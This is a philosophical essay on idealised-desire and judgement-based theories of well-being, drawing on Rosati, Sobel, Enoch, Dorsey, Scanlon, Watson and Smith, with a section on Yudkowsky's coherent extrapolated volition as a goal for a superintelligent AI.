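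Rosati's argument concerns the person who receives the advice. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, illustrates it with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To know how this feels to them, her adviser needs empathy. If the woman has none herself, she may not care what her empathetic adviser wants, just as a person who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it. Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. A person can compare liquorice ice cream with peach because eating it doesn't change her tastes. But choosing to live as a sympathetic friend or a stubbornly insensitive one also determines what she will be able to feel. To appreciate both lives from the inside, an adviser would have to change so much between them that she would have no settled personality from which to prefer either.

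Norlin replies that this shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that one couldn't exist. He adds that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. A theory could instead require her to know as much as she can. Rosati herself speaks favourably of ordinary good conditions, in which a person isn't distressed and is aware of the available information.

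This weaker standard avoids the problems raised by the first kisses and the amnesia. It is also much closer to what people do when they take a week to think over a job offer. But it makes a person's good depend more on her circumstances. If the available information includes no recording of a choir, and nobody nearby has ever sung in one, a calm person who uses that information well may still have no wish to sing.

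### Why a desire theory should idealise at all

In 2005, David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desire makes things valuable should want to improve on people's actual desires. He compared desires to a watch, in a passage Sobel quotes. People check the battery because a watch in good order is more likely to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be no point in checking. Likewise, giving Mara more information makes sense if her desires are evidence of what is good for her. But if her desires make things good for her, it isn't clear how better-informed ones would be an improvement.

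Enoch suspected that desire theorists start from actual desires, notice that these give embarrassing answers, and add ideal conditions to fix the theory. Lewis had defended such conditions by arguing that people already try to imagine things more fully when they are unsure of their value. Enoch answered that people do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that values are there to be discovered. He allowed one exception for theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, since they can keep the useful part of the practice and drop the assumption behind it. The exception is large because, as Sobel says, many of the best-known defenders of idealised desires, including Lewis and Railton, had offered their theories in that spirit.

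Sobel's main reply is that an informed desire can be accurate about what its object would be like. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, an experimenter might vary the order of the flavours and have her rinse her mouth between tastings. The experimenter doesn't need to know the answer in advance, or to think that one flavour is best regardless of what the taster likes. The precautions give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and her liking then determines the answer.

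Desires for larger things can rest on false impressions too. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. In a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines. There is therefore a reason within desire-based theories themselves to favour desires that respond to their objects as they really are. Sobel also points out that someone rigging a theory to produce convenient answers would be unlikely to choose an adviser whose opinions are almost impossible to find out.

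Enoch also argued that the main attraction of desire theories is the idea that a person's good must engage her, and that this favours the desires she actually has. Sobel thinks an informed desire is connected closely enough to the person. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse such advice because the desires they might form as a result were alien to them.

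Sobel seems right about why a desire theory should require an accurate forecast. But his argument doesn't obviously support the other conditions that theorists add. A cruel man may understand very well what his cruelty is like for everyone involved, so making him kinder would not correct his understanding. Sobel also accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't guarantee a perfect forecast, so the objections about first kisses and incomparable lives still matter to his reply.

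Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey argues that both sides of the dispute overlooked the different roles idealisation can play in a theory. According to Lemaire (2016), in *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*, Dorsey holds that something is good for a person only if she actually values it. On this view, idealisation helps determine what counts as valuing it, since she must want it now and still want it after accurately considering what it is like.

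Lemaire tests both views on a young man who badly wants to be a philosopher but has no idea what the career involves, and gets upset when anyone tries to tell him. If he could take in the facts, he would lose interest and want to be a political activist instead. On Sobel's view, activism is good for him and philosophy isn't. On Dorsey's view, neither is good for him, because he has no present desire for activism and his desire for philosophy wouldn't survive the facts. Lemaire thinks both views are wrong to give no weight to becoming a philosopher, which matters a great deal to the young man. He argues that only actual attitudes should count, though a person can criticise them from within.

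Lemaire's example does show that it would be wrong to ignore the young man's enthusiasm, but this could be because he has a right to make his own mistakes, whether or not the career is good for him. Someone designing a system to help him would have reason to respect his plans under either explanation, but his enthusiasm is evidence that they are good for him only if Lemaire's is correct.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

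In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described ideal conditions as instructions for an AI. He was writing about a possible superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, and wanted it to work out what people would want under those conditions instead of following a list of goals from its programmers.

Yudkowsky begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and the sense in which Fred wants box B his volition. The AI would model how Fred decides, change the model in specified ways, and see what the altered model chooses. In this case it would only need to correct the belief about which box holds the diamond.

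Yudkowsky's longer formula is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Knowing more covers cases like the boxes. Thinking faster lets Fred see in advance what another week's thought would show him, such as an easier way to get a banana. Yudkowsky included growing up together because people develop through living with others, and he didn't want to predict what each person would become alone in a padded cell.

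Becoming more like the people we wish we were is a much larger step. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is to protect other people. The AI examines his mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, but that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. This resembles Lewis's test of what a person wants to want, but the AI also predicts how the wish to be a better person would develop.

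Yudkowsky names three things that can make an extrapolation less trustworthy. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, as when he'll refuse a banana if he gets one and complain if he doesn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. He would readily accept a result at a short distance but find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

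The system would then look for agreement among everyone's extrapolated wishes, weighing how strong and settled they are as well as how many people have them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The system would also need much better evidence to promote something than to prevent it. If people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, that may justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling their lives with them. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the system would stop or call a programmer.

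He didn't recommend this approach to ordinary helpers. He thought that between humans, Fred's disagreement should normally settle the matter once he has heard the argument, because people are bad at predicting each other's better-informed wishes and too fond of interfering. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later restated the proposal in plainer terms. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider every argument as fast as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would act only on what most of them would then agree about. They might agree that the AI shouldn't turn everyone into paperclips, but they probably wouldn't agree on pizza toppings.

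### Whether the extrapolation can be trusted

Muehlhauser and Williamson asked whether Sobel's objections also apply to extrapolating one person's wishes, which they thought Yudkowsky's proposal might require. They pointed out that Railton was trying to say what a person's good is, so his account has to give the right answer in every case. But Yudkowsky wanted a way for an AI to find out what is good for people, and an imperfect method can still be useful.

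Even so, they thought several of the objections carried over. A person's outlook changes over time, so her idealised selves at thirty and at sixty may give different advice. The essay borrows a possible answer from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times and developing along different paths, and appoint some of them to a parliament where they vote and trade. Each member lives only one life, so she doesn't need amnesia, but she also can't compare her life with all the others. The choice of members also matters, because a parliament drawn at random might consist largely of people driven mad by their simulated lives. A detailed simulation might also be someone with moral claims of her own.

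Sobel had also worried that an idealised self, used to far better experiences, might see the ordinary person's life as someone might see surviving a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson left this objection open. In the discussion under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky traced it to the known human tendency to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, which can make people's preferences inconsistent. He argued that an extrapolation would have to remove this inconsistency anyway, and that an adviser without it would not treat ordinary life as a terrible loss compared with its own. Another participant thought that such an adviser would surely recommend raising the person to its own level.

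Yudkowsky was less confident about lives that people can judge only by living them. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. He suggested using his present values to judge his possible future experiences, including how much it would matter to satisfy the desires he would acquire. That would also exclude Parfit's drug. But Mara has never thought about choirs, so her present values may give her little basis for judging one, and the more authority they have over her future desires, the less she could learn from a rehearsal. Yudkowsky admitted that his suggestion moved the difficulty into the extrapolation procedure without solving it.

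Carlsmith asks how anyone could choose the procedure for idealising people's attitudes. His main target is the theory that idealised attitudes make things valuable, and he treats Yudkowsky's proposal as one example of how to idealise. People's goals are muddled, and the procedure is meant to turn them into a set of values. An AI therefore can't just add knowledge and leave the goals alone, as it could if they were fixed, and nobody can check the procedure by asking whether it has kept the person's values the same.

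He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. The novel might show her something or simply brainwash her, but either way she will be sure afterwards that it showed her something. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives a less sinister contrast, between a hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief and a computer scientist absorbed in a mathematical puzzle. In a more extreme case, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing around tiny mirrors. This being insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

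He considers letting people choose their own procedure. But their present views about procedures may conflict or be mistaken. If they choose after idealisation, somebody must first decide how to idealise them. The resulting person's approval of the procedure isn't enough either, because a competent brainwasher could produce that approval too.

There are several partial answers. Most reasonable procedures might lead to roughly the same place, though nobody knows whether they would. Even if they don't, Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, so the advisers could still rule out a great deal. A reader commenting on his essay suggested that people could idealise themselves in small steps, with each version approving the next. Carlsmith agreed that this was sensible, and it resembles Yudkowsky's preference for short distances. The reader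 expected this approach to become much less useful after a few steps, once people had fixed the most obvious problems and faced the hard questions about which kind of idealisation is best.

Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as advisers whom a person can choose whether to follow. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self. But if the friend can reasonably refuse, what he would want under ideal conditions doesn't settle what he should value. A defender of the judgement account would say that the friend refuses because he judges Voldemort's life not worth living.

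## How a considered judgement of worth could fix value

The judgement account depends on a difference between thinking something worthwhile and wanting it. If judging a life not worth living were only a way of not wanting it, the account would add nothing to one based on desire.

### What people value and what moves them

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, separated valuing from desiring to solve a problem about freedom. If being free means being able to get what you want, everyone who acts intentionally seems to act freely, since they evidently wanted to do what they did. Yet most people think that a kleptomaniac isn't free when he steals. Watson answers that "what he most wants" can mean either what he most strongly desires, judging by what he does, or what he most values. By stealing, the kleptomaniac does what he most strongly desires but fails to get what he most values.

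Watson traces the distinction to a disagreement between Plato and Hume, which he explains with decision theory. A person gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, estimates how likely each action is to lead to it, and takes the action with the best expected result. On Hume's view, reason is used only for the calculation, while on Plato's view it also sets the numbers, because reasoning includes judging what is good. Watson sides with Plato. He thinks that judging something good gives a person a motive to pursue it, and that appetites and emotions are separate sources of motivation, which can conflict with that motive.

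Watson's examples include a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and the original version of the squash player, who wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in the act, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson also contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him, though he counts the sex he gives up as a loss. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and from his own point of view he loses nothing by resisting them.

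Watson accepts that such complete splits are probably rare. More often, someone values what she desires, but she desires it more strongly than she values it. Mara at a quarter to one is probably like this, since she would agree that the videos are worth ten minutes. Watson doesn't think appetites are bad, either. People value eating partly because they get hungry, and most would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules kept them nourished and removed their hunger.

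Feelings of guilt aren't necessarily judgements on this account. A man might recoil from divorce because of his upbringing, and even call it wicked, yet see no justification for staying married. Watson counts his aversion as another motive independent of what he values.

He identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. The moment must be cool because a desire can temporarily distort her judgement. Mara may sincerely say at midnight that one more video is worth it, and regret that judgement at breakfast. But a person must also feel some inclination to act on a value, at least in some circumstances. If Mara never felt the slightest inclination to go to bed, in any suitable circumstances, that would count against her claim to value sleep.

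Watson's distinction also gives him an objection to Frankfurt, which applies to Lewis's theory of valuing too. A second-order desire is one more desire. If Mara wants to scroll and also wants to be rid of the urge, the fact that the second desire is about the first doesn't explain why it should represent her view. She might not care which one she acts on. Watson thinks that people usually first ask which course of action is worth taking, and that their second-order desires follow from the answer. They can also come to value things they have never desired. Mara could finally read the poster for choir auditions, judge that singing with other people would be worth an evening a week, and only then begin to want to go.

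### Worthy and unworthy desires

In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), the philosopher Charles Taylor distinguished two ways of evaluating desires. In weak evaluation, a person considers how much she wants each thing and how to fit them together. She may be hungry but decide to swim before lunch because the pool is about to close. She has nothing against eating and would do both if the pool stayed open. In strong evaluation, she ranks the desires themselves as worthy or unworthy. She may refuse to act on a wish to humiliate a colleague because it is spiteful, even if acting on it wouldn't interfere with anything else she wants.

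According to Taylor, something counts as good in a weak evaluation if somebody desires it, but a strong evaluation requires more than desire. Mara's judgement about sleep could be of either kind. If she wants to sleep only because she is tired at work, a pill that cured tiredness would end the conflict. If she thinks it undignified to let a feed of videos decide how her evenings go, she would still object after taking the pill.

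Taylor also thought that strong evaluation depends on having words for the contrasts, such as "brave" and "cowardly", and that people can describe their own motives well or badly. A man who calls his silence tactful might later admit that he was afraid. This is a reason to think that evaluations can be mistaken in ways that appetites can't. But on the judgement account, a judgement of worth doesn't have to be a strong evaluation. People can judge a hot bath worth having without thinking that the desire for it is noble.

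### Rawls's considered judgements

Watson's cool moment is a rough version of a standard that Rawls set out for moral philosophy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls described considered judgements as those most likely to reflect our moral capacities without distortion. He excluded judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from one answer. The person judging should also have the ability, opportunity and desire to reach a correct decision.

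Rawls thought these judgements were only a starting point. People should look for principles that explain their judgements, then adjust both until they fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. If a principle conflicts with a judgement someone is very sure of, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, she should probably change the principle, but she may give up a judgement she holds less firmly if the principle is otherwise convincing. Rawls also distinguished tidying up one's existing views from testing them against the serious alternatives and the arguments for those alternatives, which can change one's views much more.

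Rawls was writing about justice, and his own account of a person's good relied on her desires. But we can also apply the method to judgements about how to live. Suppose Mara thinks that her evenings on the phone are wasted because she has nothing to show for them. She then remembers an evening lying in the park with a friend, which she is sure was well spent although it also produced nothing. So she gives up the principle that an evening is wasted if it produces nothing. Perhaps she objects instead to never having really chosen to spend those evenings on her phone. That would imply nothing is wrong with staying up until one to watch a film she has chosen, and she may accept this or think again.

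Brandt objected that making a set of convictions coherent doesn't give anyone a reason to believe them. If Mara began with prejudices, she may end up with prejudices that fit together. Whether this matters depends on whether her judgement is supposed to make something good for her or to detect that it already is.

### Making something good, or finding out that it is

In *Subjectivism without Desire* (The Philosophical Review, 2012), Dale Dorsey argues that judgement makes things good for people. He agrees with desire theorists that something is good for a person only if she values it under the right conditions. But he thinks they are wrong about what valuing is. On his view, a person values something when she believes it is good for her. So the young man who dreamed of being a philosopher would not count as valuing that career just because he badly wanted it.

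Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, explains how Dorsey argues for judgment subjectivism. Dorsey starts from Railton's idea that a person's good can't be alien to them. A recovering addict may crave a drug he doesn't value, and a view on which taking it benefits him would make his good alien to him. Dorsey concludes that a person's good must depend on what they value, not on whatever they happen to desire. He then argues that valuing is a kind of belief.

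He adds two conditions because people's beliefs about their own good can be muddled. Someone may believe that being a philosopher is good for her but that nothing philosophers do all day is good for her. Or she may believe that being a philosopher is good for her only because she expects fame and fortune. As Kelley states the resulting theory, a thing is good for a person if and only if she would believe that it is, supposing her beliefs about her own good were coherent and she had fully considered the relevant ways the thing might be.

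Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, describes how the conditions work in Dorsey's later writing. A woman thinks it good for her to eat food from Julia Child's recipes and bad for her to eat French cooking. Child's recipes are French, so the two judgements are inconsistent, and Dorsey would remove whichever is weaker or more peripheral. Full consideration covers possible circumstances as well as actual ones. If someone would think it good to be President in most situations but not if she had children, then she values something narrower than being President, such as being President while childless.

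T. M. Scanlon gives judgement a different role. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that what people call desire is mostly a matter of things seeming to them to be reasons. Someone who wants a new computer keeps noticing whatever seems to count in favour of buying one, and this can happen even while he judges that the new features would be of no real use to him. Scanlon also discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's case of a man who feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees, although he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good about radios being on. It is hard to see how this urge gives him any reason to turn them on.

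Scanlon holds that reasons don't depend on the desire or the judgement. A person who desires something seems to see a reason for it, which reflection can then confirm or reject, much as a second look can correct an optical illusion. A considered judgement is usually the best evidence a person has about what is worth doing, but it doesn't determine what is worth doing.

Dorsey and Scanlon can both say that Mara is wrong about sleep if she has relied on a bad article. They disagree about whether she could still be mistaken if she knew the facts, had coherent beliefs, and had fully considered what her evenings would be like without the phone. On Dorsey's view she couldn't, because her judgement under these conditions determines what is good for her. Scanlon can say that she might still undervalue an hour in which nobody needs anything from her, perhaps because her parents treated idleness as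 a vice.

If Mara came to think this at fifty, Scanlon could say she had discovered a mistake. Dorsey could say so only if the change came from something she hadn't fully considered, or from a conflict among her earlier beliefs. Otherwise he would have to say that what was good for her had changed. People who change their minds about how to live often feel they were wrong before, which counts somewhat in Scanlon's favour.

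Scanlon can also easily explain why anyone should reflect. Mara reflects for the same reason she would check the battery in Enoch's watch, which is that she wants the right time. But he needs an answer to Brandt's objection, since coherent prejudices would be poor evidence. The objection is less of a problem for Dorsey, because he doesn't think there is an independent fact that Mara could get wrong. Instead, he has to explain what she is trying to find out when she asks whether sleep is good for her, if her own conclusion will make it so.

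### Good because someone thinks so

Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, accepts that believing something valuable is one way of valuing it, but he isn't tempted to think that things are valuable because we think they are. If chocolate ice cream is better for him than vanilla, that is because he likes it better, not because he believes it is better for him. Bramble explains in a review of *From Valuing to Value* that Sobel therefore lets only attitudes that can't be true or false, such as liking and wanting, determine what is good for a person.

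A defender of Dorsey could answer that most people believe it is good for them to eat the flavour they like. The liking then matters because of that judgement, and the theory agrees with Sobel about which flavour to order. But suppose someone likes chocolate and has a settled belief, for no further reason, that vanilla is better for her. If the belief survives full consideration, Dorsey has to say that she should have vanilla, which seems wrong. Sobel's objection is less convincing when the choice is between careers, where people are often suspicious of what merely attracts them.

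The objection doesn't apply to Scanlon, who never claimed that judging a thing good makes it good. He still has to explain why chocolate is better for one person than another, and the obvious explanation is that they enjoy different flavours. Bramble also prefers this explanation, and holds that pleasure is a particular kind of feeling. Sobel replies that pleasure is best understood as any feeling a person wants in the right sort of way, so desire would still explain why chocolate is better for one person than another.

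There is also some doubt about whether Dorsey's theory is a desire theory. In the abstract of Wall and Sobel (2025), *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, Wall identifies subjective theories by the role they give to "warrantless attitudes" in determining what is good for people. Liking chocolate presumably needs no warrant, but a belief ordinarily does. Someone who can offer no support for a belief about what is good for her seems unreasonable in a way that someone who just likes chocolate doesn't.

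### Two paradoxes

Desire theories face a puzzle that Dorsey's theory avoids. Davies illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Epimenides wants an apple, with an intensity of 5, and doesn't get one. He also wants his life to go badly for him, with an intensity of 10. On a simple desire theory, a satisfied desire adds its intensity to the value of his life and a frustrated one subtracts it.

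If his life is going badly, the larger desire is satisfied, and the total is −5 + 10 = +5. But a positive total means his life is going well, so the desire isn't satisfied. The total is then −5 − 10 = −15, which means his life is going badly, as he wanted, so the desire is satisfied if and only if it isn't.

Suppose that Epimenides has judgements instead of desires. He would have to judge that his life going badly for him is good for him, which is incoherent. Dorsey's coherence condition excludes this judgement and leaves only the one about the apple, so the total is −5. Desire theorists can't use the same solution as easily, because people can want things they couldn't sensibly believe.

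Davies argues that a different paradox affects both kinds of theory. In Davies's example, Pythagoras has made many considered judgements about what is good for him, and exactly nine have been satisfied. Together with the frustrated ones, they leave the value of his life at zero. His one remaining judgement, called Ten, is that he is better off if fewer than ten of his judgements about his own good, including this one, are satisfied. If Ten is satisfied, the total is ten, so Ten isn't satisfied. If Ten isn't satisfied, the total stays at nine, so Ten is satisfied. The theory then can't determine whether his life went well, badly or neither.

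Davies thinks Dorsey's conditions don't solve this. Pythagoras's judgements conflict only because of his circumstances, like the wishes of a customer who wants two cakes and has money for one. If only eight of his other judgements had been satisfied, Ten would have caused no trouble. This differs from the case of the woman who values Julia Child's food but not French food, because her judgements could never both be right. Full consideration may not help either. Pythagoras's dislike of the number ten began as a superstition about bad luck, but he now wants to avoid it for its own sake, and learning that ten is harmless doesn't change his mind. Dorsey can't reply that exceeding ten isn't bad for anyone, since his theory leaves that to each person's values.

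One could also disqualify any judgement that can't be satisfied alongside a person's others. Davies considers this as a reading of Valerie Tiberius's theory, on which a person's well-being depends on fulfilling values that she can fulfil together over time. But a person who values being a chef and being an accountant, and can't be both, loses something by choosing one. If the value she gives up no longer counts, the theory implies that she loses nothing.

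The paradox is less damaging than it might look, because very few people care how many of their judgements are satisfied, and nobody abandons the many other theories that have trouble with self-reference. But it removes most of the advantage Dorsey seemed to gain from the case of Epimenides. Scanlon's view faces neither problem, because it doesn't calculate how good a life is by adding up satisfied judgements.

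### When the inclination is better than the judgement

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery and feels increasingly guilty about it. He has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He sets out to give Jim up, but when two men searching for runaways ask about the man on his raft, he tells them the man is white. Afterwards, he thinks he has done wrong because he was too weak to do right. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the episode as an example of sympathy getting the better of a bad morality.

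Almost every reader thinks that Huck's inclination was right and his judgement was wrong. Watson's account of upbringing suggests the reply that Huck's guilt is no more his own judgement than the unhappy husband's aversion to divorce is. But the husband can see that he has no justification for staying, whereas Huck never doubts that he ought to turn Jim in, and would probably say so if asked in a cool moment.

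Rawls's method provides a better answer. Huck also believes that Jim is kind and has been a good friend to him, and he has never tried to reconcile these beliefs with a principle that treats Jim as property. If he did, he might give up the principle. This reply works only if he lets his sympathy for Jim count against the principle while he reflects. A defender of the judgement account can accept this, but she can no longer say that judgement is always better evidence than inclination, because Huck's sympathy was the better guide until he had reflected.

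Scanlon can at least say that Huck's judgement was false and that his sympathy responded to a real reason. The case doesn't directly affect Dorsey's theory, which is about what is good for Huck, not what he ought to do for Jim.

Watson came to doubt his own account for a different reason. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he admitted that he had been too quick to equate valuing something with judging it good. People can judge something valuable without valuing it themselves. They can also throw themselves into something because it is fun or thrilling, without thinking it best and without regret. A retired engineer might spend every weekend restoring pinball machines, agree that his time would be better spent with his grandchildren, and carry on happily. Unlike the addict, he doesn't feel defeated by his desire.

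The natural reply is that the engineer does judge pinball to be worth something, though less than some other things. Dorsey needs only this weaker judgement, because his theory allows many things to be good for a person to different degrees. He also restricts valuing, for this purpose, to what a person thinks good for herself, so opera need not be part of her good just because she admires it. But if the engineer cares more about pinball than he thinks it merits, a theory that uses only his judgement will underestimate how much it matters in his life. Watson's admission counts most strongly against the idea that a person's judgement about what is best always shows where she really stands.

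### People and animals that judge nothing good

Newborn babies like some things and dislike others, but they surely don't believe that anything is good for them. Eden Lin argued that this is a problem for any theory on which such beliefs determine what is good for a person, because babies can be better or worse off. Dogs raise the same problem, and Watson himself thought that animals have appetites but no system of values.

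Dorsey could say that his theory applies only to adults. Kelley reports that Lin answers with the case of a contented baby who grows up and becomes able to believe that things are good for her, but doesn't yet believe this of anything. The theory then implies that her well-being suddenly drops to zero, even though her pleasures haven't changed. Dorsey replies that whatever is good for a creature must stand in a favourable relation to it, which he calls kinship, and that this relation differs between kinds of creature. Once a child is able to value things, her own valuing determines what has this relation to her. That may explain why the standard changes, but it is still hard to believe that she loses anything when it changes.

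Kelley's own counterexample avoids the question of abilities. Felicity, a philosophy professor, became convinced in a graduate seminar that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She went on to have a happy marriage, children who loved her, many friends and a successful career, and she died painlessly at eighty-five with her family around her. Mallory reached the same conclusion in a similar seminar, but she was later imprisoned on suspicion of terrorism and tortured every day until she died.

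Neither woman believed that anything in her later life was good or bad for her. So on Dorsey's theory, nothing after the seminar benefited Felicity or harmed Mallory, and Felicity's later life was no better for her than Mallory's was for Mallory. Kelley finds this comparison especially hard to accept. Anyone who had to choose one of these futures for her own sake would choose Felicity's.

Felicity married and learned the piano, which might suggest that she doesn't really believe her theory. Kelley replies that she could do these things because she wants pleasure for its own sake, without believing that pleasure is good for her. But Bramble says that if he concluded that nothing matters, he would lose his motivation to live and would feel foolish about any desires that remained. Felicity, however, denies only that things are good *for* people. She can still think that friendship and music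 are good, as G. E. Moore did, and on one reading Moore also denied that anything is good for people.

Improving the ideal conditions doesn't obviously help. If Felicity's full information includes facts about what is good for her, the theory is circular, because those facts are supposed to depend on her beliefs. If it leaves them out, she may learn everything else and still not change her mind. Her belief that nothing is good for her might be irrational, but Kelley points out that she could reach it by accepting Dorsey's theory, noticing that she has no beliefs about her own good, and correctly inferring that she has no good. Scanlon can simply reply that Felicity is wrong, and he can say the same about Mallory. He can also allow that some things are good for babies, though someone caring for a baby has to rely on evidence other than its judgement.

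Goldman (2022), in *Desire versus judgment subjectivism about welfare*, tries to answer Lin and Kelley by rejecting the sharp choice between desires and judgements. He thinks a typical desire has several components, including an implicit judgement that its object is good. *Desire's Own Reasons* adopts Goldman's general view of desire. It lists being motivated to pursue a thing, feeling positive about the prospect of it and having one's attention drawn to it as components, but says only that there may also be an evaluative one.

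Goldman holds that Felicity's love for her family would normally include an implicit judgement that they are good for her, so her values conflict with her philosophy. If that judgement is missing, the components that belong to her most central rational desires determine what is good for her. Kelley had considered a related idea, that to desire something is for it to seem good. He answered that a thing can seem good to someone who doesn't believe it is good, and that seeming good isn't the same as seeming good for her.

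Felicity does have a good life according to Goldman's theory. He also allows that a person's behaviour can reveal deep concerns that she doesn't recognise or endorse. But Felicity has thought carefully about whether anything is good for her and concluded that nothing is. If her deepest desires can override that conclusion, her considered judgement no longer has the authority that Dorsey gave it.

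## Whether one state can be both a judgement and a desire

If judging a thing good were the same as wanting it, desire theorists and judgement theorists would have nothing to argue about. An example from Lewis's *Desire as belief* shows how similar a judgement and a desire can be. Your philosophy department must choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and fair-minded, and Meane is the opposite. But Meane is very slightly better at philosophy, and you vote for Meane because you believe this would be best all things considered.

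A belief about what is good seems to have moved you against everything you wanted. Lewis thinks that only desires move people, so he distinguishes warm desires from cold ones. Your desire to have Neiss down the corridor is warm, because you would enjoy it. Your desire to hire the best candidate is cold, because the prospect gives you no pleasure, but it can still decide your vote. This distinction lets Lewis keep his view of motivation, but a desire that cold is hard to tell from a judgement.

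### Three claims about judgement and motivation

Smith's 1989 paper begins with three plausible claims that seem inconsistent. The first is that a moral judgement, such as that it is right to help a neighbour, expresses a belief. The second is that anyone who makes such a judgement has some motive to act on it, though other motives may be stronger. The third is that nobody has a motive without a desire. It seems to follow that certain beliefs necessarily come with desires. But Smith agrees with Hume that beliefs and desires are distinct, so what someone believes about the world doesn't determine what she wants to do about it. He thinks the same puzzle arises for any evaluative judgement that bears on action, which would include Mara's judgement about sleep.

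Many philosophers respond by giving up one of the claims. A. J. Ayer denied that moral judgements express beliefs. Philippa Foot and Railton denied that such judgements necessarily motivate people, and thought people usually want to do what they believe is right only because of their moral education. John McDowell denied that motivation always requires a desire in Hume's sense, and thought a belief could be enough.

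Smith wants to keep all three. He defends the link between judgement and motivation by pointing out that people deliberate in order to act. If Mara could conclude that going to bed was desirable and coherently add "so what?", we couldn't explain how deliberation leads people to act. Adding a desire to do whatever is desirable raises the same problem if that desire also comes from deliberation. It must then depend on a further judgement, and we can ask why that judgement should motivate her when the original one didn't.

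The link can fail, though, and Smith takes his main example from Michael Stocker's discussion of depression. Stocker observed that illness, exhaustion, apathy or despair can weaken a person's motivation without changing her view of what is good. She may see "all the good to be won or saved" and lack the will to pursue any of it. Suppose a man who has walked with friends every Saturday for years becomes depressed one winter. He still thinks the walks are worth going on, and says so when his friends ring, but he feels no inclination to go.

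If that description is right, judging and desiring can't be the same state, since he judges without desiring. Someone who thinks they are the same could reply that he still has a faint desire, or that he no longer really believes what he tells his friends. Either may be true of some depressed people. Stocker's description is a philosopher's observation without clinical evidence, but it would be surprising if it fitted nobody.

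Smith concludes that a person who judges something desirable either has a motive to pursue it or is irrational. Stocker had rejected this because despair isn't always irrational. Smith replies that even if the despair is reasonable, a perfectly rational person would still desire what she judges desirable. Conditions like despair can also stop people from drawing obvious conclusions from their beliefs, and we readily call that a failure of reasoning.

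### Believing that one would want something

Smith reconciles the three claims by treating the judgement as a belief about a desire. In 1989 he proposed that an act is right if the person would desire to do it after deliberating according to certain principles of reason. His example is a principle of limited altruism, under which it is desirable to relieve someone's pain if one can, at least other things being equal. He later proposed a more general analysis, that judging a thing desirable is believing that one would want it if one were fully rational. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, describe this as believing that a desire for the thing would survive experience, information and reflection.

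On this analysis, Mara's judgement about sleep is an ordinary belief, which is true or false depending on what she would want if she were fully rational. The belief won't get her to bed without an actual desire to go. But if she believes she would want to go to bed if she were fully rational, and doesn't want to, her desires fail to meet a standard she accepts. So her judgement rationally requires the desire, but she can make the judgement without having the desire.

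So Smith explains why a judgement and a desire ought to go together, but he doesn't show that one state can be both. He once argued that valuing something was purely a matter of belief. His later work with Sayre-McCord still treats belief and desire as separate states, but holds that a person values a thing only if she both desires it and believes it good. Awkwardly, this implies that if the man in his bad winter has lost all desire to see his friends, he no longer values seeing them, although he thinks it as worthwhile as ever. Sayre-McCord and Smith could answer that he has a standing desire that his illness stops him from feeling.

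### Loving Leningrad and caring about justice

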